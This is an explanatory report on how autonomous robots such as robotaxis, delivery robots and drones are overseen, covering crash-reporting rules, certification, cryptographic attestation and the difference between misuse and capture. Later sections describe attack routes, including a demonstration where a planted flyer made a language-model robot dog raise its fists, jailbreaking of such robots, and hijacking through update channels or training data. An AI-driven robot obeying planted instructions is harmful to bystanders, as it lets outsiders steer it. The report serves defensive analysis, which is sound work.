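# Oversight of autonomous robots: who monitors them, how misuse and capture are detected, and how claims about them are verified

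## What an overseer of an autonomous robot needs to know

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves in the physical world without a person choosing each action. Examples include robotaxis, pavement delivery robots, many drones, and some humanoids and weapons. Companies often run many robots as a fleet, with the same software and a shared command link. The operator is the person or company that deploys a robot and may lawfully command it. An overseer is anyone charged with checking the robot's conduct, such as the operator's safety team or an outside regulator.

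Overseers look for malfunction, misuse and capture. Misuse is harmful use of a robot by someone authorised to command it. Capture is control of a robot or a fleet by someone not entitled to it, who may be an outsider, an insider or a supplier.

### How much autonomy is a lot

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) call a system autonomous when it decides for itself what to do and then does it, without a person supervising or controlling it. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, and they grade systems on a scale adapted from one that SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes for road vehicles. Under partial autonomy, the machine has full control, but a person must watch and be ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the person may look away but must respond when the machine signals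 for help. Under high autonomy, the machine performs all its planned functions in certain circumstances, such as within a defined area, and the operator may safely leave it alone. Under full autonomy, it does so in all circumstances.

"Highly autonomous" here means the top two grades. Such machines are already on the streets. The delivery company Starship Technologies claims in *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) that its roughly 3,000 robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision".

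Fisher and colleagues distinguish a machine's level of autonomy from its scope, which is how much the machine does by itself. A vacuum cleaner that also plans its own cleaning schedule has a wider scope than one that only avoids the furniture. Widening the scope can lower the level, because a machine with more to do will meet more situations that it can't handle alone. A rating of "high" also applies only to the circumstances in which the machine demonstrated that level. In June 2026 Starship Technologies announced that it would wind down its service on US university campuses and move over 1,200 robots to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States. The company regards its years on campuses as preparation for open streets. That may be right, but an overseer would want to see evidence of how the robots perform on those streets.

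A human driver does a lot of oversight without anyone calling it that. The driver knows who is steering, can brake, and can tell the police afterwards what happened. Without a driver, each of those jobs needs a substitute, and somebody now also has to know what has taken the driver's place.

### Why a robot is harder to oversee than a program

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe autonomous robots as combining features of classical industrial arms, which have bodies but little autonomy, and AI agents on computers, which can have plenty of autonomy but no body. Most of what engineers know about overseeing software also applies to these robots, but there are three complications.

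An autonomous robot can cause physical harm, which often can't be undone the way a bank can reverse a mistaken transfer. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms* that physical actions are typically irreversible, so they treat recoverability, the capacity to detect, isolate and compensate for a fault while the robot is running, as a requirement separate from robustness. They also point out that the robot and the world form a closed loop. A mistake in perception becomes a movement, the movement changes what the sensors pick up next, and the physics can enlarge the error before anything corrects it. An overseer who checks only afterwards can assign blame and prevent a repeat, but can't prevent the original injury.

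A robot's motion also limits how long an overseer has to respond. Coco Robotics' delivery robots travel at about 8 km/h (2.2 metres per second), according to HuffPost Greece's *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες*. If a warning takes three seconds to reach a distant supervisor and produce a response, the robot will have moved nearly seven metres. A car at 50 km/h would have moved about 42 metres. A late command can be worse than none, because "steer left" may have been right a second ago but wrong now. The defences listed in *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in humanoid robots, include deadline guards, which stop late commands from reaching the motors.

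Security checks use some of the same limited time. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, treats machines that sense or change the physical world as a separate category with their own performance, reliability and safety requirements. According to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of lecture notes on that guidance, real-time requirements limit which security controls an engineer can use, and safety may override security. An office laptop can freeze for a moment while it checks a password, but the same delay could be dangerous in a robot crossing a road.

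An overseer also needs to know about the robot's surroundings. Unlike a server in a locked building, a delivery robot works on the pavement among strangers, some of whom dislike it. *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Business Times, describes Americans kicking, tipping and beating delivery robots throughout the year. One man in Los Angeles set a toppled robot upright and three hours later found the same robot on another corner, where a pedestrian was kicking it. Several companies have remote supervisors who help robots in trouble, but a spokesperson for the Philadelphia police said her department learns of such attacks only if people report them.

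Kicking a robot mostly leaves its operator with a repair bill, but an overseer also has to worry that someone patient and quiet could use the same physical access to tamper with it. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, warned that a tampered or substituted sensor can lead a robot to misjudge what is in front of it. So an overseer can't simply assume that a robot returning to the depot at night has not been altered since it left in the morning.

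### The parts of a robot system

A robot delivering a pizza across a city uses sensors to collect data about its surroundings. These include cameras, satellite positioning and, on many robots, lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An onboard computer receives the data and runs the robot's programs. One of these is a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The model outputs a decision such as "wait" or "go round the pram", and motors turn that decision into movement.

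Some of the newest robots use a single vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a written instruction and produces movements. Perlo and colleagues explain that it generates these movements one small piece at a time, much as a chatbot generates text. They also note that people can talk robots built on language models into breaking their safety rules, as they can with chatbots.

The remaining parts connect the robot to its operator. A command link, typically over the mobile network, carries orders to the robot and sends video and status data back. At the operator's end, a cloud service assigns deliveries, stores maps and tracks the fleet. An update channel distributes new software, and it deserves attention because one bad update can change every robot in the fleet overnight.

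Feng and colleagues sort these parts into four layers: the physical sensors and motors; the operating system and the software that passes messages between components; the algorithms for perception and decision-making; and the cloud, with its data and updates. Their main point is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. Someone who makes a lidar sensor give false readings may cause a collision, but a stray reflection can trigger the same failure without an attacker. An overseer who looks only at the crash may be unable to tell an attack from an accident. Shah makes a similar point about surgical robots, where a jerk of the arm could come from an attack, a fault in the machine or human error.

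### The four questions

Nearly everything an overseer could want to know about a robot falls under one of four questions.

1. **What software is running?** This covers the ordinary code, the learned model and the settings, on this robot, now.
2. **Who is giving the commands?** The order may come from the rightful operator, or from someone who has got hold of the operator's means of giving orders.
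3. **What did the robot do?** The answer is a history: where it went, what its sensors picked up, what it decided, what it hit.
4. **Can it be stopped?** And if so, by whom, how fast, and in what condition does it come to rest?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A robot with approved software will carry out a thief's order just as it would its owner's. The rightful owner can send a lawful order to a robot whose software somebody altered last week. A complete record of a collision doesn't prevent the collision, and a stop button is useless to a supervisor who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Every safeguard available today partly answers some of these questions, and when it answers one well, it is easy to forget the rest.

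Keeping a useful history of a robot's actions and stopping it safely are both harder than they look. Fisher and colleagues argue that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit stored or because speeding looked like the only way to avoid an accident, and its movements may be identical in both cases. Shah points out that a software emergency stop is itself a target, since a rival who can trigger it can halt a competitor's factory. A stationary robot can also cause harm. The Business Times reports that delivery robots have blocked ambulances.

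### Watching, verifying and intervening

Monitoring means watching the robot, verification means demonstrating a claim about it to someone who does not take the claim on trust, and control means being able to intervene. People use the three terms almost interchangeably, which causes much confusion.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is meant to cover autonomous mobile machines better than older rules did, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. It requires a supervisory function. According to a summary by HMS Networks, which sells products in this area, a supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely (monitoring) and stop it safely remotely (control). These abilities help the supervisor run the machine, but they don't help a neighbour check the company's account of an accident.

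How much evidence is enough to verify a claim depends on who doubts it. An operator's video feed may fully satisfy its own safety team but prove little to a court that suspects the operator of editing it. Outsiders often lack even basic facts. *Delivery robots' presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026) reports that the delivery company Avride declined to tell the local news site ARLnow how many robots it runs in Arlington, Virginia. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether a set of records covers the whole fleet.

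Certification is a familiar form of verification. Fisher and colleagues describe it as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and they stress that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. Certification is useful, but a certificate issued for a robot model in March doesn't establish what software a particular robot of that model is running in October.

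### Hashes, keys, signatures and roots of trust

Digital verification relies on a few tools from cryptography, and the ideas are simpler than the mathematics inside them.

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. The common standard SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same hash, and changing a single letter yields one that looks completely unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. An overseer who holds the hash of the approved software can therefore compare it with the hash of the robot's software instead of reading millions of lines of code. A match means that the two files are the same, but not that the approved software was any good.

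A secret key is a long random number that only its rightful holder should have. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer computes the hash of a message and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and the key, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed. An operator can sign each software update, and its robots can refuse any update that fails the check.

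A valid signature shows only that someone who could use the private key signed exactly this message. That person may be a thief, and the message may be false or old. For example, a recording of yesterday's order to unlock the lid still carries a valid signature today. Engineers therefore put a time or a fresh random number in each message so that the recipient can tell how recently the sender produced it. This property is called freshness.

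Some part of the robot has to compute the hash of the robot's software, and if the main computer does it, altered software can simply output the approved number. A second program could check the first, but it could be altered too. The chain of checks has to end at a component called the root of trust, which one definition in NIST's *roots of trust* describes as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted." The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe it as a small secure component that measures software and typically holds long-term secrets. It is usually a chip or part of one. With such a component, a robot can give a distant party evidence of what software it is running, a procedure called remote attestation.

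A component is called "trusted" because everybody depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. If the root of trust is unreliable, so is every check that depends on it.

### A fleet of 10,000

A firm with 10,000 delivery robots, each making 20 deliveries a day, would complete 200,000 deliveries a day and 73 million a year.

The fleet's size is realistic. Coco plans to grow from about 1,000 robots to 10,000, according to HuffPost Greece. *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026) reports the Chinese maker Neolix's claim that more than 30,000 of its larger delivery vehicles are at work in over 320 cities, though that is a maker's count, not one operator's fleet. The assumed rate of 20 deliveries a day is generous. Starship Technologies' published running total rose from 7.1 million deliveries in 2024 to 9.6 million in 2025, or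 two to three per robot per day for a fleet of around 3,000.

Deliveries fail in such a fleet every day even when nobody interferes with the robots. Serve Robotics, another delivery company, claimed a completion rate of 99.8% in The Robot Report and a newer figure of 99.9% in NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At those rates, the imaginary firm would have between 200 and 400 failed deliveries a day. If somebody captured a single robot and all 20 of its deliveries failed, the day's failures would rise by 5 to 10 per cent, an increase that rain could just as easily cause. If the captor let the robot finish its rounds and used it only to film through windows, the number of failures wouldn't change.

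## Who watches autonomous robots today, and what each of them can see

If a captured delivery robot films through windows while finishing its rounds, its operator has the best chance of noticing, because the operator has the robot's video, its position and the orders it received. Almost nobody else gets any of this information while the robot is moving. Outsiders mostly find out afterwards, and much of what they learn comes from the operator.

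| Overseer | What it receives | When | Dependence on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Video, position, status, commands | Live | None, but the robot itself supplies the data |
| Manufacturer | Diagnostics, software versions, crash data | Live or soon after | None if it runs the fleet itself; otherwise the contract decides |
| Regulator | Certificates or safety cases, crash reports, answers to formal questions | Before launch in some places, otherwise afterwards | Heavy, though police reports and complaints help |
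| Accident investigator | Wreckage, recorded data, interviews | Afterwards | Partial: it can demand evidence but may need help reading it |
| Insurer and court | Claims, police reports, records that a judge orders a party to hand over | Months or years afterwards | Heavy |
| Outside researcher | Published crash data, company safety reports | Afterwards | Almost total |
| Public | Whatever happens in front of them | Live, but only nearby | None for sightings |

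### Operators and manufacturers

An operator's staff may advise a robot remotely as it moves, and they can usually replay events afterward. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about crash reporting, the US road safety regulator NHTSA assumes that companies running driverless cars normally monitor all their crashes. It also expects them to describe those crashes in detail, since the cars carry many sensors and tend to have advanced recording equipment.

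The manufacturer and the operator are often the same company. Tesla builds the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, and also runs the taxi service, so no separate manufacturer can notice what the operator misses. Tesla has begun inviting some customers to buy Cybercabs, with deliveries planned for December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). A private owner would be entitled to command the car but would presumably know much less about it than Tesla.

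When different companies make and operate a robot, they may hold separate records of the same event. NHTSA used to require both to report a crash, and its public data page warns that companies sometimes reported different values for the same crash. Since June 2025 only one company has to report, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA regarded the extra reports as duplicates, and for counting crashes they were, but a second account from a company with its own records is one of the few easy ways to check whether the first is accurate.

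### Self-certification and crash reports in the United States

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears to fall short, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. The agency doesn't normally approve a car before it goes on the road. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, but none yet covers how well a car drives itself. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to gather data for the first such standard, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

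Once driverless cars are in service, crash reports become a primary source of information about possible defects. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies named in it, currently 106, to report crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

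The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. It has until the 15th of the following month to report a less serious crash if it expects damage above $1,000, or if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Similar rules apply to cars with driver assistance, where a human must keep paying attention, but only for the more serious crashes. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on driver assistance. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

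A company has "notice" of an alleged crash when it hears of it from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. The reporting deadline runs from that point, so the company can't put off reporting by opening a long internal inquiry.

But the order only covers crashes. If someone captured a robotaxi and used it to follow a person home, the company would not have to file a crash report with NHTSA unless the car hit something or contributed to a collision. NHTSA also declined to collect near misses or total mileage. Without mileage figures, 40 reported crashes could mean that a company's cars are dangerous or just that it runs a lot of them. The order also defines a motor vehicle as one built primarily for public roads, which seems to exclude robots built for sidewalks. The imaginary firm with 10,000 delivery robots might therefore never send NHTSA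 a crash report.

Some commenters on the scheme in 2026 wanted the reports to be independently verified. NHTSA replied that this wasn't necessary at present, arguing that it would delay information the agency wants while the evidence is fresh and would raise companies' costs. It added that it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates some incidents itself. This is a reasonable defence of an early-warning scheme, and it works well enough when someone else saw the crash. But if a car scrapes a wall in an empty car park at night, the company may be the only source.

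### The Cybercab audit

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla had certified that it met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day, after passengers had begun riding in the cars, and announced it the next day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a one-page case record, gives an estimate of 1,000 cars, while NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes only dozens on the streets at launch.

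The word "applicable" matters because Tesla maintains that the Cybercab is exempt from federal rules on manual controls, according to DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. One of those rules requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab doesn't have. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for cars without manual controls, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. Under the proposal, onboard systems would have to control the braking, so a manufacturer couldn't rely solely on brake commands from outside the car. The old rule stays in force until NHTSA finishes the new one.

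On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. The agency asked how Tesla had decided which standards applied to the Cybercab, and whether it had certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them. It also asked about the size of the fleet, where it operates and at what speeds, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026) reports that the agency also asked whether passengers can move the car with the touchscreen. That question concerns who can give the car commands as well as its equipment.

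Tesla asked NHTSA for eight weeks beyond the original deadline of 30 September, was given until 30 October, and answered on time. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information. The public docket contains little besides a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which relays the car news site Electrek. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the rest stays confidential.

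None of this is evidence that the Cybercab is unsafe or illegal. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) points out that such an audit isn't an allegation of misconduct. NHTSA closed an earlier inquiry into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after Zoox did what the agency had requested. Unlike Tesla, Zoox then obtained an exemption, granted in July 2026, to deploy up to 2,500 cars a year for two years. One condition gives NHTSA a continuing say in how those cars operate by allowing it to issue operational authorisations and update them as the technology matures. NHTSA's questions to Tesla came through an investigation that began after launch.

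On 19 November, eleven weeks after the audit began, Tesla extended the Cybercab service to Dallas. By then, the crash database listed eight Cybercab crashes. Four happened in Austin at no more than 5 mph while the car was operating as a robotaxi, and nobody was hurt in them. The other four involved test drivers using driver assistance. One happened at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway, and another put someone in hospital. Tesla withheld its written accounts of those four crashes as confidential, so the public can't tell who was at fault, as UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) notes.

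NHTSA can read accounts that the public can't. But the audit concerns how Tesla certified a design, so it doesn't show what software a particular Cybercab is running or who is commanding it.

### Permits and police notices in California

California also checks autonomous vehicles before deployment. Under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy commercially. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, an organised argument, supported by evidence, that the system deals with a wide range of safety concerns. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues, 2026) explains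 that the DMV can refuse or revoke a permit. The manufacturer still supplies the evidence, but it has to persuade the DMV before it can proceed.

Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the DMV's new rules don't change those requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Some of the DMV's rules took effect immediately, and others take effect in stages.

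Reports to the DMV will cover system failures, cars that get stuck and hard braking, as well as collisions. These reports can reveal problems before anybody gets hurt, which the federal order mostly can't. The DMV also gets figures on miles travelled, so it can calculate how often these events happen.

The rules also give people outside the company a bigger role in oversight. Police in San Bruno once pulled over a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Officers can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. These notices create a record of bad driving that doesn't come from the manufacturer's own data.

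In California, emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. These rules have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that a week later NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement", so such powers are needed. But in two minutes a car at 50 km/h can travel about 1.7 km. The officials also have no command link of their own, so their order may achieve nothing if the company's link is down or someone else controls it.

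### Britain and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can call a car self-driving only if the government has authorised it. The safety principles behind an authorisation must aim for cars that drive at least as safely as careful and competent humans. A named company is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the car is in charge. Companies can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, so overseers can't yet judge the scheme by its results.

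The Act also provides for statutory inspectors, who will investigate incidents much as specialist branches already investigate air and rail accidents. They will try to establish why an incident happened and how to reduce the risk, without assigning blame. Engineers may therefore be more willing to talk to them than to the police.

A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for adoption in June. The draft requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system that an authority can audit, present a safety case, and monitor and report on its cars in service. The UN's main agreement on vehicle approvals lets member countries recognise one another's certificates. The United States doesn't belong to that agreement, so manufacturers there will still certify their own vehicles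 even if the regulation is adopted.

### Investigators, insurers and courts

Accident investigators start work only after an accident, but they can examine it in more depth than most regulators do. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of NHTSA, can demand records but can't order a recall. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, which no bystander could have known. The board invites manufacturers to help with fact-finding because they know their own systems best. Investigators who need that help have to decide how far to rely on it. They investigate only a small share of crashes.

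Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car generally compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so it has a financial reason to seek the data and question the manufacturer's account. In American civil cases, a judge can order a company to hand over records it would not publish voluntarily. But someone has to sue and know which records to ask for, and the case may settle before anyone else sees them.

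### Researchers and the public

Outside researchers rely heavily on the crash file that NHTSA updates each month. A company may ask to keep three fields out of the public version: the car's automation version, whether the car was within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written account of the crash. These are among the details researchers would most want.

Companies publish safety reports too. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), Tesla reported in October that its driverless cars had covered more than 3.11 million miles since January without an injury. That figure leaves out miles with a safety monitor on board and miles in test Cybercabs that have steering wheels. Tesla chose which miles to count, and outsiders can't recount them, though the figure may be accurate. Outsiders can still learn something from the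 federal file. Electrek found that in 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, so a good record in that service is weak evidence of how the cars would do on a motorway.

Members of the public are the only outsiders who routinely see robots at work. NHTSA uses their complaints to look for crashes that companies failed to report. To report one, a witness has to know that the car was driving itself. In October 2026, NHTSA proposed a standard for optional cyan lamps that would identify self-driving cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

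### Drones, household robots and humanoids

Most civilian drones in the United States must broadcast their identity, their position and the location of their control station while they fly. The police, or anyone nearby with suitable equipment, can pick up the signal without asking the operator. Outsiders rarely get live data like this, and even here they rely on the drone's own equipment to produce it. Armed forces mostly oversee their own drones.

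No general scheme in the United States or the EU gives an outside body routine data on how household robots and humanoids behave in people's homes. An American maker must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and employers must report deaths and severe injuries at work, including any that involve a robot. Neither duty is likely to reveal that someone is using a humanoid's cameras to spy on a family. The family can watch the robot, but they can't see where its video goes. In practice, the maker is usually the only one monitoring.

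The EU's AI Act may change this a little. Makers of high-risk AI systems will have to build in automatic event logging and design the systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Makers and users will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. The later date would apply to most robots, if the duties cover them at all. Cars come under their own approval laws, and the logging and oversight duties don't bind them directly. Whether the duties apply to a delivery robot or a humanoid depends largely on how the amended Act and the Machinery Regulation divide responsibility for such machines. Even where the duties apply, the logs stay with the company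 until an authority asks for them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses capture more directly. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, both to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty extends to products already on the market, so it can cover a household robot bought last year. It doesn't cover cars under the EU's vehicle approval law or products made exclusively for defence. It also starts only when the maker becomes aware of the problem, so a maker that doesn't look for intrusions will have little to report.

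### Trade secrets, security and dependence

Companies have good reasons for not publishing everything. A detailed crash account can reveal to a competitor how the software interprets a scene, which may have taken years to develop. A full description of how staff reach a car remotely could help someone who wants to capture the car, and camera footage shows passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. NHTSA still receives the full crash accounts when the public doesn't, and Tesla answered its questions under oath.

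Critics worry more that the information comes from the companies themselves. When NHTSA kept the crash-reporting order in 2025, Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) complained that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report. A truckers' association objected to "unverified assurances from industry" in a 2026 submission to the government, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Confidentiality increases the reliance on companies because fewer people can catch mistakes in what they report. Federal law stops NHTSA from sharing confidential material even with state governments, whose police and road engineers deal with these cars every day. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary transparency and evaluation programme, although in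 July the Transportation Secretary called for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing.

The companies have the stronger case for withholding some technical details. Marking a whole file confidential is harder to defend, and NHTSA's instructions for crash reports call for narrow confidentiality claims. The critics are right about dependence, and the companies' reasons for secrecy don't really answer them. A company could give a regulator a hash of each day's records, which would reveal practically nothing about their contents but would expose any later change. NHTSA turned down "cryptographic audit ledgers" in 2026 as outside the scope of a crash-reporting scheme, and did not claim that they would reveal confidential information.

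## Misuse and capture: how control passes to the wrong people

A company's records can show which command a robot received without showing whether the sender had the right to give it. If a delivery robot follows a woman home, she can't tell from watching it whether its navigation has failed, its owner told it to follow her, or a stranger is steering it.

### Malfunction, misuse and capture

To classify an event like this, an overseer has to establish whether a person chose the behaviour and whether that person was entitled to command the robot. The event is a malfunction if nobody chose the behaviour, misuse if someone entitled to command the robot chose it, and capture if someone without that entitlement did, even if no harm follows.

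Law and contract determine who is entitled to control a robot, whereas a password only determines whose commands the system accepts. A former employee whose account is still open can log in, but any robot he then commands is a captured robot. Current staff are harder to classify. A remote assistant who uses the camera access her job gives her to spy on a neighbour is misusing the robot. If she borrows a colleague's login to access robots outside her job, she is capturing them, even though she works for the operator.

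Engineers more often divide such problems into safety and security. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) repeats a definition in which safety concerns the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, and security means keeping the surroundings from disturbing the robot. Malfunction is mainly a safety problem and capture mainly a security problem. Misuse fits neither category well, because the robot works as designed and nobody has broken in.

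### Hard cases

An owner who orders a lawful robot to stalk someone is misusing it. Stalking is a crime, but the owner is entitled to command the robot, so a check on who sent the order would find nothing wrong. But if one member of a couple moves out, loses access to their shared robot, and gets back in through his former partner's account, he has captured it. This is true even if he gives the same order, because he is no longer entitled to command the robot.

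An employee who sells access to a robot commits misuse, and the buyer commits capture. The operator's records may show only the employee, because the buyer uses the employee's login.

A maker that sends a hostile update through the proper channel has captured its customers' robots, because the customers agreed only to let it maintain them. If the maker also runs the fleet, as Tesla does with its robotaxis, it is the lawful commander and the same update is misuse. A seizure by a fleet's own commanders is especially hard to check, since they may also control the evidence. Some cases are less clear, such as an update that starts uploading more video under a vague clause in the terms of sale. A court might have to decide whether the maker was entitled to do that.

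A thief doesn't control a stolen drone until it responds to his commands, but an attacker can also take control of a drone before physically possessing it. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* that the attacker forced it to land by jamming and faking satellite positioning signals. The United States hasn't confirmed this account, so Iran may have captured the drone in flight or only picked it up after it failed and came down.

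Someone who jams a robot's signal doesn't gain command of the robot, so jamming alone isn't capture. Shrestha and colleagues also describe a 2012 accident in South Korea in which an S-100 drone crashed into its control vehicle, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military reportedly investigated whether North Korean interference with satellite positioning caused the crash. If it did, "sabotage" would describe the crash better than "capture".

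The hardest case is a robot that follows instructions somebody has planted in its surroundings. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reported in June 2026 that VicOne, which sells security for cars and robots, had demonstrated this at a Taiwanese conference. A robot dog had learned to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and take up a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer. When the researchers put a flyer containing words about combat in front of the smiling woman, the dog raised its fists. Because VicOne had trained the model itself, the demonstration shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would happen with a robot on sale.

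Someone who plants a flyer to make a robot strike has briefly captured it without logging in. If the robot strikes because a boxing club innocently put up a poster with the same words, it has malfunctioned. The camera images and the robot's decisions could be identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out who put up the sign and why.

### Where control enters

How a captor takes control largely determines how many robots they capture at once and what evidence they leave. One kind of evidence is a changed software measurement, meaning the hash of the robot's software no longer matches the approved one.

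| Where control enters | How many robots at once | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | One at a time | Damage, missing hours, changed software measurement |
| Local radio link | Those within range, or more if the attack spreads | New command source nearby, often a changed software measurement |
| Cloud account or fleet server | One owner's robots, or the whole fleet | Unusual requests at the server, perhaps nothing on the robot |
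| Remote operations centre | Every robot that the desk can reach | Commands from a valid staff login |
| Update channel | Every robot that accepts the update | Changed software measurement, with a valid signature |
| Training data | Every robot that runs the model | Possibly none |

Taking over robots by physically altering them one at a time is slow. If each took half an hour, altering the imaginary fleet of 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour days. But a captor may need only one robot if it contains a key that also gives access to the others.

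A local radio link, such as Bluetooth, normally limits a captor to robots nearby, but that limit disappears if a captured robot can attack others. If each captured robot in the imaginary fleet took over one more every night at the depot, the number would double nightly, and all 10,000 would be captured within 14 nights. Real captured robots wouldn't meet uncaptured ones so regularly, but an operator can't rely on that to protect the fleet.

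The rightful operator may also fail to notice a second controller. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on three flaws in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), one flaw could let an intruder join a live session without the operator noticing, and another could let an intruder cut the operator off altogether. The advisory listed no fix.

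In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and found that DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). He could see live video and floor plans of strangers' homes. His credential was genuine, but the servers did not limit it to his own vacuum. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* notes that a spy could have done the same without the owners knowing.

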